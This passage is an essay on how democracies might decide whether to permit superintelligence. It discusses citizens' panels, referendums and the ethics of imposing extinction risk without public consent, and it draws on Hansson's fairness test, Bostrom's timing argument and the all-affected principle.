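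Critics thought the money already spent had swayed the panel. The Dissolve blames the nuclear industry and conservative newspapers for repeating this "sunk cost fallacy", the mistake of continuing a project because of what has already been spent on it. A panel on superintelligence would hear a similar argument about data centres. But the argument doesn't always persuade people, since Austrians had rejected a nuclear plant that was already finished.

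In the imagined country, the organisers would set the question and choose the experts, so both sides would need a veto over the briefing material. The unsure 10% would probably form opinions, but it is harder to say which way they would go. Participants in Meta's forum grew more positive about AI. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's later forum on AI agents, *People Shaping AI*, Americans and Indians became open to riskier uses if the agents had safeguards such as asking for approval. That suggests some movement towards licences. But both forums had technology companies as partners, and an agent's mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, are a much smaller risk than an AI that nobody can switch off.

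A panel's vote also cannot settle a near-even split. The margin of error is about 4.4 points with 500 members and about 15 with 40, so a vote of 21 to 19 would not show which side had a majority in the country. South Korea's 19-point gap was larger than sampling error would be likely to produce. A closer result would be useful mainly for the reasons people gave and any conditions both sides accepted.

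People who weren't on the panel and disagree with its conclusion might ask why they should obey a few hundred strangers. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests publicising the panel's reasons through the media and advocates, so that others can follow how it reached its view. A government could also put the panel's proposal to a referendum. Panels normally only advise, so a parliament can ignore their conclusions or immediately reverse them.

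Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would give assemblies a narrower task. They are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but not to diagnosing a technical failure, which needs specialists and speed. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped to set beforehand. This division of work is sensible, but the imagined country's assembly would still face the hardest part, because its two sides disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

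### Where superintelligence differs

Britain took eight years from appointing Warnock's committee to passing the law. A country that began the same process today would finish in 2034. The swarms of AI agents that Amodei warned about in September could arrive before then, even if they come several years later than he predicted. South Korea's three-month process is a more realistic model, but its panel had to answer only one yes-or-no question about a familiar technology.

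The Austrian government knew exactly what it was deciding about, because the plant was already built and could not run without permission. Superintelligence would come from a few private companies whose strongest models outsiders rarely see. A commission or panel would depend for much of its evidence on those companies, which have large sums at stake in the outcome. But a law would have to bind only a handful of firms with enormous, visible data centres, which is easier than policing every fertility laboratory.

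Foreign competitors matter more for superintelligence than they did in either European case. A laboratory abroad that kept embryos alive for twenty days would not have harmed Britain, so Britain could make its own rule. Austria had no working nuclear power station in 1986, but fallout from Chernobyl still reached it. A country that forbids superintelligence will likewise get little protection if a rival builds it, so some voters who would otherwise support a ban may prefer a licence. None of the four methods gives people in the rival country a vote, so a ban would need a treaty as well as majority support at home.

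Permitting superintelligence may be irreversible, so a divided country has reason to start with a ban, which it can lift later. It could forbid superintelligence for two years, say, while a citizens' panel considers what risk is acceptable and a commission looks for a measurable limit, and then require parliament to vote again. Those who favour licensing would be guaranteed a second decision, and their opponents would gain time. But during those two years people could die whom a safe superintelligence might have cured, and the country could lose its lead if others kept building. Both sides would also have to agree on whether the ban lapses or continues if parliament misses the deadline, since either default favours one side.

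## Whether building superintelligence requires public consent

Whichever procedure a democracy uses to decide about superintelligence, a moral question remains: whether a company may build something that could kill everyone before those people have agreed to the risk. Many critics assume that it may not. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," wrote Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. In steps, the argument is:

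1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their agreement, or without a fair procedure that stands in for it.
2. Building superintelligence would impose a grave risk on everyone.
3. People have not agreed to this risk, and no fair procedure has approved it.
4. So nobody may build superintelligence now.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows. It supports a ban on building superintelligence only until people agree, not a permanent ban.

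### Why drivers need not ask permission

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people his models might endanger.

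But people impose small risks on strangers all the time without asking. Every driver slightly raises the chance that someone else will die. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. He saw that setting a limit, such as one in a million, fits badly with traditional theories of rights, which count even the theft of a pin as a violation. Because these theories set no minimum size for a harm, they have no clear basis for setting a minimum probability.

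Requiring everyone's consent does not work either, because each person would have a veto over what others do. One neighbour could stop another from driving, and the driver could stop the first from heating a house with coal. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates". He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right gives way when the exposure belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which the exposed person benefits.

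Driving can pass this test. The people drivers endanger may drive too, and even those who don't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Airline passengers choose to fly, and people living under the flight path face a tiny risk from a system they can also use. Elected governments license drivers and certify aircraft, which already substitutes for asking everyone, and the survivors of a crash can change the rules afterward.

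Superintelligence would have more trouble passing Hansson's test. He added the word "equitable" because of an imagined society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than outside society. If superintelligence enriched a few companies while everyone shared the danger, it would fail for the same reason, even if everyone gained a little. He also points out that losses from many small risks even out over many decisions but that nothing could even out a nuclear war, and the same is true of human extinction.

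There is a precedent for taking such a gamble without asking the public. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead, although their report called further work "highly desirable", as Häggström recounts. They at least had the excuse of a war, and they were right about the physics, but that does not show they were entitled to decide for everyone.

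The first statement is therefore too strong if it requires each person's agreement, but plausible if a fair procedure is enough. Hansson's test does not mention a vote, but someone has to judge whether the system is fair and works to everyone's advantage, and the companies that would profit from it are poorly placed to judge that.

### The harm done by waiting

Nobody knows how likely superintelligence is to cause human extinction. Many experts put the chance that future AI will cause it at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2%. For comparison, road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Häggström adds that risks accumulate when companies release one model after another. If each release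 carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

The best reply is that waiting also kills people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die on the table but will certainly die without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately gives people more years on average than never building it when

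(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing. It would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years to the average life. The 97% figure also comes from comparing building now with never building. When Bostrom lets people wait for safety research, most of his scenarios favour a delay of between zero and a few years. Such a delay could leave time to consult the public, but some people whom a superintelligence could have saved would die in the meantime. About 62 million people die each year, though even a superintelligence could not save all of them.

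In Bostrom's analogy, the patient decides for herself whether to have a risky operation. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected on the forum LessWrong that his analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner decide. People may care about their children's lives, or about living in a world they understand, as well as about how long they live. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, adds that its writers know of nobody who has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure. A patient may accept a risky operation for herself, but that does not entitle her to impose the risk on other patients.

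Many philosophers also distinguish between killing people and failing to save them. On that view, developers would be responsible for deaths their machine caused, but voters who chose to wait would not be responsible in the same way for deaths from cancer. People who judge actions only by their results reject this distinction. Even those who accept it should admit that a ban denies some people a chance of survival they want to take. Bostrom's argument is a serious reason to vote for building superintelligence soon, but it doesn't show that developers may build it without a vote.

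### Whether anyone has agreed

Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines three kinds of consent to projects that would deliberately alter the world's climate. They apply to superintelligence as follows:

- Explicit consent means that people actually say yes. Nobody has asked them to, and Dario Amodei has admitted that "no one" elected him, according to Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*.
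- Implied consent is inferred from what people do or fail to do. Using a chatbot might seem to qualify, but someone who asks one for a recipe has not accepted a risk of extinction.
- Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would agree to if someone asked. Hansson objects that reasonable people handle risk differently. Someone who judges a choice by its worst outcome would refuse superintelligence, while someone who goes by the average might accept it on Bostrom's figures.

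A better answer from the companies' defenders is that voters elected governments that allow this work. Representatives decide most things without consulting the public on each one. But the US Congress has allowed the development of superintelligence only by failing to forbid it. Häggström thinks real democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. The 2026 midterms did not meet that standard, because they were mainly about the economy and the state of democracy.

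Polls cannot supply the missing consent, just as telling a pollster that surgery sounds worthwhile does not give a hospital permission to operate. Respondents give quick answers about a machine that does not exist, knowing that nothing will happen as a result. Their answers also depend on the alternatives offered. Support for a ban, for example, fell by two-thirds when voters could choose safety standards instead.

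For the same reasons, polls are weak evidence that the public firmly refuses consent. People can dislike a technology without wanting to forbid it, yet Émile Torres writes in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that companies that took democracy seriously would stop all research on more capable AI because the public doesn't like AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a more useful *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Even that poll measured support for a temporary pause, and it combined two policies.

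The argument from consent needs to show only that people have not agreed, not that they have refused. Polls are good evidence that they have not agreed, at least for the United States. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, only 16% accepted the development of superhuman AI under current conditions.

### A vote of 51 to 49

Suppose a country holds a well-run referendum and 51% vote to build superintelligence. The other 49% have not consented. The majority's approval can substitute for their consent only if the procedure treats them fairly, which is harder when the decision may be permanent.

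Whether a vote is fair also depends on who votes which way. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. If a ten-year delay made superintelligence much safer, most 20-year-olds would live to benefit, but most 85-year-olds would not. If the vote split by age, an older majority could therefore risk decades of younger people's lives, or a younger majority could deny older people their only chance of a cure.

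One response is to give more votes to people with more at stake, but equal votes are easier to defend because there is no neutral way to compare a young person's 60 expected years with an old person's last chance. With equal votes, a narrow majority would be a fair substitute for consent only if both sides had accepted the rule before they knew who would win. People who feared for their lives would probably insist on a higher threshold.

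### When one country says yes and the rest say no

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain, while others suffer worse storms. Fung and Gray ask in *The All-Affected Principle* whether people in the harmed countries should have any say if American voters fully support the project.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. A version appears in Roman law. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he also saw that it might imply letting people vote in other countries' elections. He recalled a Latin American friend who had half-seriously suggested that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

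In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin accepts much of what made Dahl uneasy. He argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together, because they affected one another most. Now that people can strongly affect others far away, he thinks the right to vote should extend across borders. Superintelligence would be an extreme case, since a developer in San Francisco could endanger a farmer in Kenya as much as its own neighbours. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so on this principle their approval could not substitute for everyone else's.

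A rival principle gives a vote only to people whom a law binds. It might seem to exclude the Kenyan farmer because American law would permit the project without requiring him to do anything, which is a poor reason to ignore someone whose life is at risk.

As Goodin himself acknowledges, his principle determines who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, but not which matters those are. Nor does it guarantee campaigners the answer they want. Surveys have often found people in China and India, which contain about a third of humanity, more optimistic about AI than Americans are. A refusal would also affect foreigners, including sick people in poor countries who might have gained most from a cure. A worldwide vote is unlikely. An agreement among governments representing most of the world's people would be more practical, provided that no single government had a veto, since that would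 bring back Hansson's stalemate.

### Approval won by the builders' own advertising

Suppose a company may build superintelligence only if a majority of voters approve, and 45% do. It advertises superintelligence as a way to find cures for cancer until approval reaches 51%. The company has then largely created the permission it needed. If a company can shape the public opinion that authorizes it to build, the consent is circular, and the approval requirement in practice only makes the company advertise first.

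Consent can be valid even when it was won by someone who stands to gain from it. A surgeon may gain from an operation she recommends, but the patient's agreement still counts if she describes the risks honestly and he is free to refuse. Campaigners against superintelligence also advertise, so a rule that discounted all opinions shaped by paid persuasion would discount public opposition as well as approval.

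AI companies can persuade people in a way that surgeons and campaigners cannot, because many voters will ask the companies' own chatbots about superintelligence. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that people might feel unqualified to resist a judgment they believed to be superintelligent, and that their trust would become "blind deference". The circularity problem would be at its worst if the public approved superintelligence on the advice of an almost superintelligent machine.

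Three conditions would break the circle: information, independence and a real possibility of refusal.

Voters would need to know how widely experts disagree, what developers' own tests have found and what people might lose if development were delayed. The companies hold most of this evidence. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Developers should therefore have to publish their test results well before any vote. Wong doubts that people can give informed consent when the science is deeply uncertain. But volunteers in early drug trials accept unknown risks, and their consent is valid if they understand how much is unknown.

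*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Independence means that neither the builders of superintelligence nor their opponents write the question, choose the experts or run the vote, though the companies could still speak to the assembly. Excluding governments is sensible where a president has already taken a side. A good check would be whether public approval lasted after people had heard the best case against building superintelligence and the advertising had stopped.

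Finally, for consent to be meaningful, a public "no" would have to stop the work. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable, and that once people accept this, "we stop asking whether it should be built" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). Two-thirds of Americans already expect companies to build it, so some people who later approve may only be resigned to it. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which leaves room for public discussion of limits but not of whether to continue.

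A "no" vote would also mean little if a rival country built superintelligence anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that could help by postponing superintelligence for decades. The vote would have to come before the final stages of development, because withdrawing consent would not stop a system that had escaped control.

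Under these conditions a company could still influence public opinion, but it would no longer control the evidence, the question or the consequences of the answer.

### Those who reject consent as a test, and those who want more than consent

Some people would leave the decision to experts, since most voters know little about AI. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* replies that expertise alone does not give anyone legitimate authority, which depends on permission from a community of equals who can attach conditions to it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which is about who should choose the values that AI systems follow, sets a harder task for democrats. Those who object to expert rule as illegitimate coercion must show four things:

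- that AI's rules can coerce people
- that this coercion would be unjustified
- that democratic approval would make it justified
- that a decision by experts could not prevent the wrong

The dispute over superintelligence is mostly about the last point. Experts may be the best judges of whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 10%, but they cannot determine from their knowledge whether other people should accept either risk in return for longer lives.

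Others think that necessity can override consent. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent to cooling the planet "is not absolute", given how bad the climate crisis has become. A developer could similarly argue that superintelligence is needed to fight disease, or that a reckless rival is close to building it first. The argument about a rival is more persuasive, because a careful developer who got there first might reduce the danger to everyone. But each competitor can say this about the others, and the company making the claim benefits from it. Someone outside the industry would therefore need to judge whether an emergency justified ignoring the public.

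Another group considers public consent necessary but not sufficient. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, requires scientific agreement on safety as well as public support. Wong notes that consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery, but that a decision may still be illegitimate without consent. This is the most defensible position on superintelligence. A majority could approve a machine that was likely to kill everyone, and its approval would not make the machine safer. The majority also could not consent for young children or people not yet born, who would have no vote but would live with the result the longest.
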